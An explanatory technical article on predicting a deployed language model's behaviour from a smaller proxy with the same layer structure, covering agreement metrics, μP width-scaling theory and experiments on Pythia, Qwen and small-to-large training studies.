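# Predicting a deployed language model's behaviour from a smaller model with the same layer structure

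## What a proxy shares with the production model, and what it is asked to predict

A proxy model is a smaller or cheaper language model run in place of a deployed one, the production model, to predict what the production model will do. People use a proxy when the production model costs too much to run as often as a thorough test needs, or when its owner keeps the internals closed, so that outsiders can send prompts and read replies but cannot inspect the computation in between. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that most tools for studying a model's internals need full access, while the interfaces of most widely deployed models offer at best the log-probabilities of a few output tokens, and some offer none. The user often wants to know how the production model will respond to one particular prompt, such as whether it will answer yes, refuse, or get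 a sum wrong.

It is hard to test the natural guess that the best proxy is a narrower model with the same stack of layers as the production model. Models with the same stack nearly always have other things in common, and predicting "what the model will do" covers several tasks of very different difficulty.

### From a prompt to a probability

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Its length is the model's width, and the number of layers is the model's depth.

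In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer usually holds an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the hidden state is a running sum. After layer l it equals

h(l) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(l) + m(l)],

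where h(0) is the starting vector for the token, and a(k) and m(k) are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer k contribute.

After the last layer the model rescales the state to a vector z. It then takes the dot product of z with a stored vector u for every token t in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score, and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z · u_t) / Σ_s exp(z · u_s).

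The model picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

For a yes/no question only two of those probabilities matter, and the log-odds put them into one number:

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (u_yes − u_no).

The large sum in the denominator is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. A model that gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20% has log-odds of log 4, about 1.39. A negative value means the model gives "no" the higher probability. Chlenski and colleagues note that this cancellation makes the log-odds useful both to people who can see only the model's outputs and to people who can see its internals. An outsider can compute them from two log-probabilities, and inside the model they are a linear function of the final hidden state.

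Researchers with access to hidden states use the same geometry in linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a direction in hidden-state space whose dot product with the state scores whether a property, such as falsehood, is present. A steering vector is added to the hidden state to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Neither carries over directly between models of different widths, since neither addition nor the dot product is defined between a vector with 2,560 entries and one with 4,096. Transferring them requires a matrix A that maps the proxy's states to the production model's. Chlenski and colleagues show that if such a matrix exists and also lines up the two models' yes-minus-no directions, one model's log-odds are approximately a constant multiple of the other's. Poorly correlated log-odds therefore rule out a good map of this kind, but a strong correlation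 is weaker evidence for one because it tests a single direction out of thousands.

### Layer topology, and what else two models can have in common

Layer topology means the number, order, type and connections of a network's layers, but not their width or weight values. The term is not standard. Papers usually write "architecture", which tends to include width, or they list depth and width.

Two models can have the same number of layers and still differ in topology. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists both Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, but Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The order of layer types matters too. According to Qwen, the Chinese developer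 of the 2026 Qwen3.5 family, the 4B model repeats a four-layer pattern eight times, with three layers of linear attention, which takes less compute, followed by one layer of ordinary gated attention. A 32-layer model with ordinary attention throughout would have the same depth but a different topology.

Besides topology, a proxy and a production model can share:

- the tokenizer, without which a token-by-token comparison hardly makes sense, since the two models choose from different vocabularies;
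- the training data, and separately the order in which training presented it;
- the initial weights, the random numbers from which training starts. Two models of different widths cannot share these in full, because their weight matrices have different shapes;
- post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, to refuse some of them and to answer in a certain style;
- the trained weights themselves, as when the proxy is a copy with each weight stored in fewer bits (a quantized copy) or a version that someone has trained a little further.

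General ability also belongs on this list, although it results from the other properties. Two capable models agree on many questions simply because both answer them correctly.

Sibling models, the sizes that a developer releases as one family, usually share the tokenizer and much of the training data, but often differ in depth. The table gives the layer counts and widths of some well-known siblings. The Pythia figures come from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a family of models built for research. The Qwen3 figures come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) and the published configuration files, and the gpt-oss figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The Llama, Gemma and Mistral rows follow *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*.

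| Models | Layers | Width | Same layer topology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M and 1.4B | 24 and 24 | 1,024 and 2,048 | yes |
| Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B | 32 and 32 | 2,560 and 4,096 | yes |
| Qwen3 4B and 8B | 36 and 36 | 2,560 and 4,096 | yes, apart from the output table |
| Qwen3.5 4B and 9B | 32 and 32 | 2,560 and 4,096 | yes, apart from the output table |
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | 16 and 24 | 2,048 and 2,048 | no: depth |
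| gpt-oss 20b and 120b | 24 and 36 | 2,880 and 2,880 | no: depth, number of experts |
| Llama 8B and 70B | 32 and 80 | 4,096 and 8,192 | no: depth |
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | 42 and 46 | 3,584 and 4,608 | no: depth |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B | 32 and 32 | 4,096 and 4,096 | no: type of layer |

The "output table" is the set of vectors u used to score the vocabulary. Qwen's configuration for the 4B model reuses the table of input vectors as the output table, while the 8B model has a separate one. The Qwen3.5 pair differs in the same way but otherwise has an identical layer pattern, as Qwen's description of the 9B model confirms. The difference is small and adds no layer, but it affects the step that turns hidden states into probabilities.

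Few pairs of models in the same family have exactly the same number of layers. Pythia's eight main sizes make 28 pairs, of which two have equal depth. The six dense Qwen3 models make 15 pairs, of which two also have equal depth, including 0.6B and 1.7B with 28 layers each. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) also lists 14M and 31M Pythia models with six layers, like the 70M model, but models that small are poor proxies for anything people deploy. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) gives depths of 24 to 64 layers for Qwen3.5, a family that includes a 40-layer mixture-of-experts model. People who pick a smaller model from the same family as a proxy therefore usually change the depth without meaning to.

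Even the best-matched pairs are not perfectly controlled. Pythia comes closest to a controlled experiment, since Biderman and colleagues trained every size on the same data in the same order, with the same batch size. But they lowered the learning rate as the models grew, from 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ at 410M to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ at 1.4B. The 32-layer pair, 2.8B and 6.9B, has a more awkward problem, because the two models may not share a data order. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left the 2.8B model out of its results after finding a possible mismatch between the released checkpoints and the training order.

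Qwen3 raises a different difficulty because Qwen post-trained its 0.6B to 14B models by distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher was Qwen3-32B or the 235B flagship. The post-trained 4B and 8B models therefore have the same depth and were also both distilled from these larger models. If the 4B model predicted the 8B model's behaviour better than that of the 40-layer 14B model, the cause could be depth, or it could be that the 4B and 8B models are closer in ability. If the 4B model predicted the 64-layer 32B model well, distillation might explain that despite the difference in depth. The base versions, which precede post-training, avoid the distillation problem, but nobody deploys them as assistants.

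The remedy is to train a series of models for the purpose. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes a series of six models with 32 layers each and widths from 512 to 3,072. All six have the same tokenizer, data mixture, number of training tokens and optimisation procedure. Only the width and the quantities tied to it, such as the number of attention heads, change. The models in such series are small by commercial standards (the one of width 2,560 has 2.7 billion parameters).

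The layer structure itself seems to influence the geometry of a model's hidden states, but this offers little support for using one model to predict another's behaviour. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* computes a geometric summary of how hidden states accumulate through the layers, for trained models and for the same architectures with random weights. Scaled by depth, the two values for Qwen3.5 4B were 0.034 and 0.047, and they differed by at most 0.018 across the model families with both measurements. Architecture and initialisation thus largely set the order of magnitude, and training changes the value modestly. A network with random weights produces gibberish, however, so two models can match on a measure like this and have no behaviour in common.

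### What there is to predict

The narrowest task is to predict which token the production model ranks as most likely to come next in a given text, and what probability it assigns to that token. Users more often care about the final answer, which may come after a long stretch of written reasoning. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b uses an average of over 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Over that many tokens, one early difference in wording can lead two models to reason differently, though they may still reach the same number. Two models can therefore agree closely on next tokens but give different answers, or the reverse.

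A proxy can help predict whether the production model will answer correctly without reproducing its wrong answers, for instance if the proxy tends to have low confidence on questions the production model gets wrong. For behaviours such as refusal, the quantity to predict is often a rate. This can be the share of prompts that the production model refuses, or the share of repeated runs on one prompt that end in refusal, since a model that samples its tokens may refuse on some runs and comply on others.

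Last comes the reason for the answer. A workable version of this is to delete one sentence of the prompt and record how far the log-odds move:

Δℓ = ℓ(whole prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence).

A large change means the answer depended on that sentence. Prediction fidelity is how well the proxy's outputs track the production model's across prompts. Attribution fidelity is how well the two models agree on which parts of the prompt matter. High prediction fidelity does not imply high attribution fidelity, and Chlenski and colleagues found that attribution fidelity was the lower of the two in a comparison of eleven models.

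All of these differ from predicting an average score, the measure most published comparisons of model sizes report. On the 2024 AIME problems, without tools and at medium reasoning effort, OpenAI gives scores of 80.4% for gpt-oss-120b and 80.0% for gpt-oss-20b. The two models have the same width, tokenizer and style of post-training, but differ in depth and number of experts. The smaller model's score predicts the larger model's average to within 0.4 percentage points. But with these scores, the two models could succeed or fail together on nearly every problem, or on only about 60% of them.

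The phrase "proxy model" adds to the confusion because researchers who study training data already use it for small models that forecast how a change of data will affect a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 57 million and 760 million parameters on each of ten training distributions, then correlated the small and large models' losses (a measure of prediction error) across the ten. The large models used 175 times as much compute as the small ones. For average loss, the squared correlation was 0.99 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and 0.65 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The losses could correlate this strongly even on tasks where the small models were no more accurate than guessing.

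That last result makes sense because the small model only has to respond to a change in training data in the same direction as the large one, not predict its answers. Khaddaj and colleagues also looked at single test examples, and found that the correlation was high for the great majority of HellaSwag items but less dependable for SQuAD. In those comparisons, they held the test example fixed and varied the training data. Someone whose production model has already finished training needs to compare two fixed models as the prompt varies.

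### Measuring agreement

Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which both models rank the same token or answer first. It is easy to explain and it throws away all information about confidence. KL divergence keeps that information. If P is the production model's distribution over the vocabulary and Q the proxy's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)],

which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as the proxy gives low probability to tokens that the production model favours. The two measures can point in opposite directions. Let the production model give "yes" 51% and "no" 49%. A proxy at 99% and 1% agrees on the top answer and has a KL divergence of about 1.57; a proxy at 49% and 51% disagrees on the top answer and has one of about 0.0008. Anyone who wants to know how close the production model is to changing its mind should prefer the second proxy. KL divergence also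 requires a common vocabulary and, strictly, the probability of every token in it, which closed interfaces do not provide.

For yes/no tasks, the squared correlation r² between the two models' log-odds across prompts requires much less access. It is the fraction of the variation in the production model's log-odds that a straight-line function of the proxy's log-odds accounts for. Because r² ignores constant offsets, it is 1 if the proxy's log-odds are always five higher than the production model's, even though the proxy will answer "yes" to many prompts where the production model answers "no". Correcting such an offset requires running the production model, though only a few times. A set of questions with clear right answers also inflates r², because two competent models will both have high log-odds on true statements and low ones on false statements, even if their log-odds are unrelated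 within each group.

Plain agreement has the same problem, and here we can calculate its size. Suppose the production model answers 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, the proxy answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so they also agree when both are wrong, which brings total agreement to 74%. Observing 74% agreement is therefore no evidence that these two models have anything in common beyond usually being right.

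Chance-corrected agreement takes this baseline out:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the expected agreement is 74%, an observed agreement of 74% gives κ = 0, and an observed agreement of 82% gives κ of about 0.31. The result depends heavily on how one defines chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common version, computes expected agreement from how often each model outputs "yes". If both output it half the time, the expected agreement is only 50%, so κ for our two unrelated models, which agree 74% of the time, is 0.48, high enough to look respectable. The baseline computed from the models' accuracies is more informative for judging a proxy.

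Even that baseline is a little too low, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose both models answer every question in the easy half of the test correctly, while in the hard half the production model is right 80% of the time and the proxy 60%, with independent errors. Their overall accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but they now agree on 78% of the questions. A safer baseline is the production model's agreement with unrelated models that are as accurate as the proxy.

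AUROC is the usual measure for a behaviour that is either present or absent, such as refusal. It is the probability that the proxy gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt on which the production model shows the behaviour than to a randomly chosen prompt on which it does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on how common the behaviour is, which makes studies easier to compare but can mislead in use. If the behaviour occurs on one prompt in a thousand, and a proxy flags 90% of those prompts and only 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of the flagged prompts will show the behaviour.

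All of these scores should be compared with a noise ceiling, which is how often two runs of the production model on the same prompt agree. If the model answers "yes" to a prompt on 80% of runs and "no" on the rest, then 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs of runs will agree. A proxy with exactly the same probabilities, sampled in the same way, would also score 68%, so the missing 32% should not count against the proxy. A forecaster who always predicts "yes", the more likely answer, can beat this ceiling by being right 80% of the time. A fair comparison therefore requires running the production model more than once and stating whether the proxy's prediction is one sampled reply or its most probable one.

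## Theory and controlled training: what changes when only the size changes

Theory gives one reason to expect a narrow model to behave like a wide one with the same layers. If we train networks of the same depth at greater and greater widths, then under suitable scaling rules their output on any given input approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the random initial weights. Two networks close to this limit must also be close to each other, so the narrower one would predict the wider one's output on each input. The argument only works for models with the same layer structure, because a different structure has a different limit.

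### The limit, and how quickly networks approach it

The argument needs scaling rules because width affects how a network learns as well as how much it can learn. Take a simple feed-forward network with N units in each hidden layer. Each layer computes its vector from the previous one by

h(l+1) = (1/√N) · W(l) φ(h(l)),

where W(l) is a matrix whose entries start as random numbers of about unit size, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function of each entry. Every entry of the new vector is a sum of N random terms, and the factor 1/√N keeps that sum at the same typical size whatever the width. The last layer, L, feeds the output

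f = (α/√N) · w · φ(h(L)).

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues use the constant α to explain how parameterizations differ. With the standard choice, α = 1, the hidden vectors change during training at a rate proportional to 1/√N. An extremely wide network of this kind can still fit its data, but its internal features hardly move from their random starting point. With α = 1/√N and a learning rate adjusted to match, the features move at the same rate at every width. This is the maximal-update parameterization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the theory to adaptive optimizers, the kind developers use to train language models.

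As N grows under μP, the entries of a hidden vector behave more and more like independent draws from a single distribution. The next layer's output depends on averages over those draws, and an average over infinitely many draws is not random. This holds at every layer and every training step, so the limiting output f∞(x) for an input x depends only on the data, the training procedure and the topology.

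A real network misses this limit partly by a systematic shift and partly by an amount that varies with the seed, the number that fixes its random initial weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan developed the theory of these deviations in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023). To leading order,

f_N(x) ≈ f∞(x) + b(x)/N + s(x)·ε/√N,

where b(x) sets the systematic shift, s(x) sets the size of the random part, and ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1.

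This gives a rough forecast of how good a narrow proxy could be. If the proxy has width n, the production model has width N, and their seeds are independent, their outputs differ on average by b(x)·(1/n − 1/N), and the variance of the difference is s(x)²·(1/n + 1/N). For a proxy half as wide as the production model, the variance is 3s(x)²/N, compared with 2s(x)²/N for two full-size copies of the production model with different seeds. The typical random gap is therefore only √1.5, or about 1.22, times as large for the half-width proxy as for a full-size copy. At a quarter of the width, the factor is about 1.58. The proxy's own width matters most, because the systematic gap never exceeds b(x)/n in size, however wide the production model is.

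These figures assume that both networks see the same data in the same order for the same number of steps, use μP's scaling, and are wide enough that the smaller terms missing from the formula don't matter. The networks must also have the same depth, since *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) describes μP as a method for increasing width "given a fixed depth". Any post-training must match too, and it often doesn't in released models. Qwen, for example, trained its smaller Qwen3 assistants on the outputs of larger ones.

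Long training is a further difficulty. Let K be the matrix that records how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. For a squared-error loss, and leaving aside the order of matrix products, the error that remains after training for time t is about

Δ(t) = exp(−∫K∞ dt − (1/N)∫K₁ dt) · y,

where y holds the target values, K∞ is the matrix in the wide limit and K₁/N is its first correction. The correction may be tiny at each moment, but it adds up over the whole of training and sits inside an exponential. A width that is ample for a short run can be too small for a long one.

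### Where outputs agreed across widths, and where they stopped agreeing

Vyas and colleagues tested whether networks of practical size are wide enough. They trained image classifiers and small language models at a range of widths under μP, with the same data in the same order at every width. The classifiers were versions of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. The main language model was a four-layer transformer trained to fill in hidden tokens in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The number of attention heads stayed fixed while each head grew wider. The networks in each series had the same layer structure and training method but different widths and initial weights.

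The researchers recorded the logit, or raw score before conversion to a probability, that each network gave to the correct answer on held-out images and tokens, and measured how far it was from the widest network's logit. This distance shrank steadily with width on all the tasks, and so did the distance between each network and the next wider one. Attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on each other token, also became nearly identical at large widths. On an easy image task, even the small jumps in the loss from one batch to the next matched early in training.

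The width at which a network's loss curve nearly matched those of much wider networks depended heavily on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, a width of 128 was enough for one full pass through the data. ImageNet, a harder image set, required a width of about 512 for four passes, and Wikitext-103 required about 4,000 for one pass.

A required width of about 4,000 is a problem for anyone who wants a small proxy, because deployed models such as Llama 8B and Qwen3 8B have a width of 4,096. The necessary width also grows with the length of training, and Wikitext-103 has only about 100 million words, while Pythia's training run covered 300 billion tokens. For a modern language model, 4,000 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Vyas and colleagues saw this growth in a separate test. When they trained GPT-2-style models on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, the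 loss curves agreed early and then separated, with the wider models staying together for longer.

Using the correct answer's score also makes the test more lenient than a user of proxies would like. Two networks can give the right token the same score and still favour different wrong tokens when they fail, and the user often wants to predict a production model's mistakes and refusals.

Networks of different widths behaved even less alike when training reused data. On a set of 200,000 images that the networks saw many times, their training losses did not converge at any width the researchers could try, although their test performance did. On 50,000 images, half of them with wrong labels, test performance also differed by width. Transformers trained with standard parameterization did not move steadily closer to the widest one as width increased, and at large widths the chosen learning rate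 was too high for them to learn properly. This matters for released sibling models, because a user can rarely be sure that the developer scaled all of them by μP.

A single wide network outperformed an average of several narrow ones trained from different seeds. Averaging removes the random term in the formula above, and about three networks are enough to get most of the benefit. But it leaves the systematic shift, b(x), which was much larger than the random variation at narrow widths. A user cannot simply subtract this shift, because it differs from input to input.

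Vyas and colleagues partly explain the shift using a simplified setting, in which a network learns a polynomial while its features stay nearly fixed. Such a network learns some components of a function quickly and others slowly. Width barely changed these speeds, but in narrower networks more of the target function fell into the slow components. The researchers saw a similar pattern in their trained image classifiers. If the same holds for language models, a narrow proxy would lag most on whatever its architecture is slow to learn, and its errors would be spread unevenly over prompts.

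The formula also fails late in training. After one pass through Wikitext-103 or two through ImageNet, the loss followed a power law in width, C·N^(−β) + D, with an R² above 0.99. But theory requires β = 1, and the fitted exponents differed between tasks and were far from 1. The networks still seem to approach a limit, but nobody can use the 1/N terms to calculate how far a particular language model is from it. Vyas and colleagues also limit their claim to networks trained for the same length of time, so it doesn't cover a developer who trains each larger model on proportionally more data.

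### Later tests, and training at realistic scale

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) directly compares finite networks with the infinite-width limit instead of with the widest network available. Over 100 seeds and widths from 64 to 65,536, μP networks stayed closest to their limit, and standard ones deviated more. But the distance varied a lot between seeds, so a small average distance guarantees little about any one pair of networks. The comparison of outputs covered only the first two to ten training steps.

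Evidence from longer runs suggests that some differences due to width persist. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* follows language models of six widths through five stages of pretraining, with eight seeds each, for a total of 240 checkpoints. It measures how often the update direction computed from a few training texts fails to line up with the direction computed from a few test texts. Such mismatches became rarer with more training at every width. At equal numbers of training tokens, a model of width 1,024 kept its advantage over a narrower one throughout. This is evidence that matched training does not erase the effect of width, although the difference in learning may not lead to different answers.

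Much of the practical evidence for μP concerns the less demanding task of tuning the learning rate on a narrow model and reusing it on a wide one. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) lists several industrial training runs that relied on such methods. This requires the best learning rate to be the same at both widths, but the two models' answers can differ. In *Extending μP* (2026), the best learning rate for Llama-2-style models had already settled at a width of 128, whereas loss curves on Wikitext-103 became consistent only at a width of about 4,000. Still, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) cites seven papers in which reusing the learning rate had mixed results on language and image-generation models. According to *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), the transfer is exact only at infinite width, and a proxy that is too narrow leaves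 an error that finer tuning cannot remove.

A more serious objection is that the theory's assumptions stop holding soon after training begins. μP sets the learning rate on the assumption that each weight update aligns equally well with the incoming activations at every width. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that this was true only very briefly at the start of training. The reason is the batch size, B, which is the number of examples used to compute each update. An update changes the output on one of these examples partly through that example's own contribution and partly through interference from the B − 1 others. If a layer has C inputs and the examples are unrelated, each interfering term is about 1/√C as strong as the example's own contribution. The terms have random signs, so their sum is about √(B/C) times that contribution.

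The infinite-width theory assumes that C is much larger than B, which makes the interference negligible. The paper's Llama experiments used batches of 1,048,576 tokens (B) and layers with at most 6,144 inputs (C). By the formula, the interference would be about 13 times as strong as the example's own contribution in the widest layer, and about 45 times as strong in a layer with 512 inputs. The interference therefore depends on width, contrary to what μP assumes. The assumption holds fairly well early in training, when the examples are related and all push the network in similar directions. This objection weakens the theoretical argument for same-depth proxies but does not refute the idea, because two models could still give similar answers as a result of learning from the same text, even if neither is near the infinite-width limit.

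### How much depth matters compared with a new seed

The theory predicts a common limit only for models of the same depth. Consistent with this, *Extending μP* finds that the best learning rate carries over across widths but not consistently across depths. That finding doesn't establish whether the outputs also diverge more when depth changes, and the best-known evidence on that question comes from image classifiers.

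Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, compared the hidden states and errors of networks with many combinations of width and depth. Networks that were large relative to their training data had long runs of neighbouring layers with nearly identical hidden states. These runs differed between trained networks, while the layers outside them were often similar across widths and depths. Wide and deep networks with about the same overall accuracy also made different kinds of errors. In one comparison, the researchers trained many copies of a deeper, narrower network and many copies of a shallower, wider one. Errors on individual images differed more between these two groups than between two groups of copies of the same network.

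Because that comparison controls for both accuracy and seed, it supports the view that topology affects individual predictions. But it averages over many retrained copies, which brings out small, consistent differences. Someone using a proxy has only one copy of each model, so the variation between seeds may hide the effect of depth.

Khaddaj and colleagues note that training the same architecture on the same data with a different seed can give widely different results, so they average over several trained copies when estimating how training examples affect a network. This variation implies a limit on how closely any proxy discussed in this section can match the production model. If a second copy of the production model, with the same topology and width but trained with a different seed, answers a tenth of prompts differently, a narrower model trained independently is unlikely to match the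 original more closely. Shared initial weights could in principle raise this limit for models of equal width, and they matter a great deal in distillation.

The decisive experiment for language models would be to train four models on the same data in the same order: a wide model, a second copy of it from another seed, a narrower model of the same depth, and a model of a different depth with the same accuracy as the narrower one. Comparing their answers prompt by prompt would show whether matching the depth makes the smaller model a better predictor of the wide one. None of the studies in this section did this. Vyas and colleagues varied only the width, so they had no model of a different depth to compare with, and Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith worked with images.

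### Hidden states and weights in a same-depth Pythia pair

Pythia 1.4B and 410M come close to the narrow half of that experiment. Both have 24 layers and the same data and tokenizer, but the 410M model is half as wide. Their learning rates do not follow the scaling the theory requires. In *Wiring Beats Blending*, Yenugula (2026) compared what the two models compute internally and then tried to convert the larger into the smaller.

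To compare the models' internals, Yenugula ran both on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens each and pooled the hidden states over each passage. Yenugula then fitted a linear regression at every layer, using 8,000 of the passages, to predict the 410M model's states from those of the 1.4B model. On the remaining 2,000 passages, the regression explained 84% of the variance, averaged over layers (R² = 0.844). A map restricted to rotating the states and rescaling them all by one factor reached 0.717. Most of the relationship is therefore a change of coordinates, as if the two models stored similar information along different axes. The fit was weakest in layers 3 to 5.

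The weights were much less alike. The token vectors are the fairest weights to compare, because both models have one row for each token in the same vocabulary. A linear map between the two tables of vectors explained 25% of the variance for the input vectors and 39% for the output vectors. Yenugula compared the layers by compressing the 1.4B model's weight matrices to the shape of the 410M model's. The compressed matrices were further from the real 410M weights than a matrix of zeros would have been.

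The two models arrived at similar hidden states with quite different weights. This is good news for proxies, since a user cares about what a model computes, but it is unclear how much it helps. The map runs from the wide model to the narrow one, and a user of a proxy needs the opposite direction. A linear map from 1,024 numbers can reach only a 1,024-dimensional part of the wide model's 2,048-dimensional space, so the 84% doesn't establish how well the small model's states would predict the large model's. Pooling over 128 tokens also averages away details that could decide the next token. A yes/no answer depends on a single direction in the final state, which could easily lie in the 16% that the map misses.

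There is also no comparison between models of unequal depth, so the alignment cannot be attributed to both models having 24 layers. Training on the same text might be enough to produce it.

The attempt at conversion also bears on the idea of making a proxy by cutting down the production model itself. Yenugula measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The genuine 410M model scores about 15.6. The compressed 1.4B model scored 181,242, worse than random weights at about 66,000. Mixing a model's internal coordinates breaks every operation that treats them separately, such as attention heads and the rescaling before each block. Keeping half the coordinates intact and deleting the others gave a perplexity of 11,509, which is still useless.

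The cut-down weights were a better starting point for further training than random weights. After 30 million tokens, the best converted model reached a perplexity of 80.2, compared with 1,519 for a model that started from random weights. After a billion tokens, two of the leading conversion methods reached 40.3, compared with 57.4 from scratch. A model trimmed in this way would need a lot of new training before it resembled any working model, and perplexity does not measure whether it would then resemble the one it came from.

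Part of the method adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted coordinates, and this helped much less when the conversion also removed layers. For the pair with equal depth, the adjustment, used without the method's other refinement, cut the perplexity after 30 million tokens from 356 to 114. For the conversion from Pythia 410M to 160M, which also drops 12 of the 24 layers, perplexity fell from 118.5 to 113.2, a change within the noise. Yenugula's explanation is that the adjustment can repair a narrowed layer but cannot replace a missing one.

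### Small models that react to training data as large ones do

Khaddaj and colleagues trained small and large models on ten datasets and found high correlations between their losses across those datasets. These correlations do not establish that a small model predicts a large one prompt by prompt. Six of the datasets each came from a single kind of source, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers or Markdown files, and the other four came from data-selection methods. The table shows R² for the tests with figures at both gaps in training compute.

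| Test | 175 times less compute | 370 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, had an R² of 0.97 at the smaller size gap, but Khaddaj and colleagues report that the smallest models became unreliable on both TriviaQA and SQuAD. These models had about 40 million parameters, while the large one had 760 million.

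This kind of prediction does not require the two models to have the same layer structure, since the R² was 0.99 between a 10-layer and a 24-layer model. The appendix lists small models with 10 layers and widths of 384 and 640, and a large model with 24 layers and a width of 1,536. The models in each pair did share a training distribution. The exact gap between the main small model and the large one is uncertain, because the appendix gives the small model 82 million parameters and 85 times less compute, while the main text gives 57 million and 175 times.

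However, a small model can predict how a large model's loss varies across training datasets without predicting how it varies across test items. For example, the loss on test item x after training on dataset D could be a(D) + b(x) for the small model and a(D) + c(x) for the large one, where b and c are unrelated. Khaddaj and colleagues held the item fixed and varied the dataset, and under that comparison the two losses would be perfectly correlated for every item. Someone with one finished production model and many prompts is instead varying the item while the dataset stays fixed, so the correlation between the losses would be the correlation between b and c, which is zero.

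Real models are less extreme than this, since a hard question tends to be hard for both the small and the large model. But the example shows why small models at chance accuracy, as on HellaSwag and the causal-reasoning test COPA, could still track the large model's losses. The ten datasets also ranged widely, from Markdown to Wikipedia, which makes a high R² easier to reach than it would be for a developer choosing between two similar mixtures.

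The results on single test items have the same limits. Khaddaj and colleagues show one item each from SQuAD, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, with R² values of 0.65, 0.91 and 0.97. Even with an R² of 0.97, a developer can forecast only how changing the training data would alter the large model's loss on that item. To learn the loss itself, someone would have to run at least a few large models.

Khaddaj and colleagues also ran a comparison in which only the width changed. They trained ResNet-18 at a quarter of its normal width and at twice its normal width on many altered versions of an image set. On each of four test images, they compared the two networks' margins, which measure how clearly a network prefers the right label. R² was between 0.97 and 0.99, no higher than for HellaSwag or C4, where depth changed as well. These figures rest on averages over eight trained copies of each network, and averaging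 removes much of the variation between seeds that a user with a single proxy would face.

In a related experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used narrow networks to estimate how much each training image contributes to a wider network's loss on a test image. On ImageNet, they used these estimates to predict how the widest network's loss would vary when it trained on random subsets of the images. Predictions based on estimates from the widest network itself had a rank correlation of about 0.21 with the true losses, and those from networks a thousand times smaller reached about 0.19. The narrow networks did almost as well, but both correlations were low. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current estimation methods and the randomness of retraining.

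### Forecasting a benchmark average

Developers also use small models to forecast how well a large one will do on a whole benchmark. For reasoning tasks, they can't do this by simply testing the small model on the same benchmark. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, followed models through training on up to 3.75 trillion tokens. The accuracy of large models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose steadily, while that of a model with 1 billion parameters was mostly noise and trended downward.

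Their alternative, called rBridge, ignores the small model's answers. A much stronger model first writes out a solution to each problem. The small model then reads that solution, and the score is the average over its tokens of

−log p(token) × weight(token),

where p is the probability that the small model gives to the token. The weight reflects how confident the stronger model was in writing it. This puts emphasis on the steps of the argument and less on matters of layout or phrasing. A small model that cannot solve a problem may still find a correct solution less surprising as its training goes on, and that improvement is smooth enough to measure.

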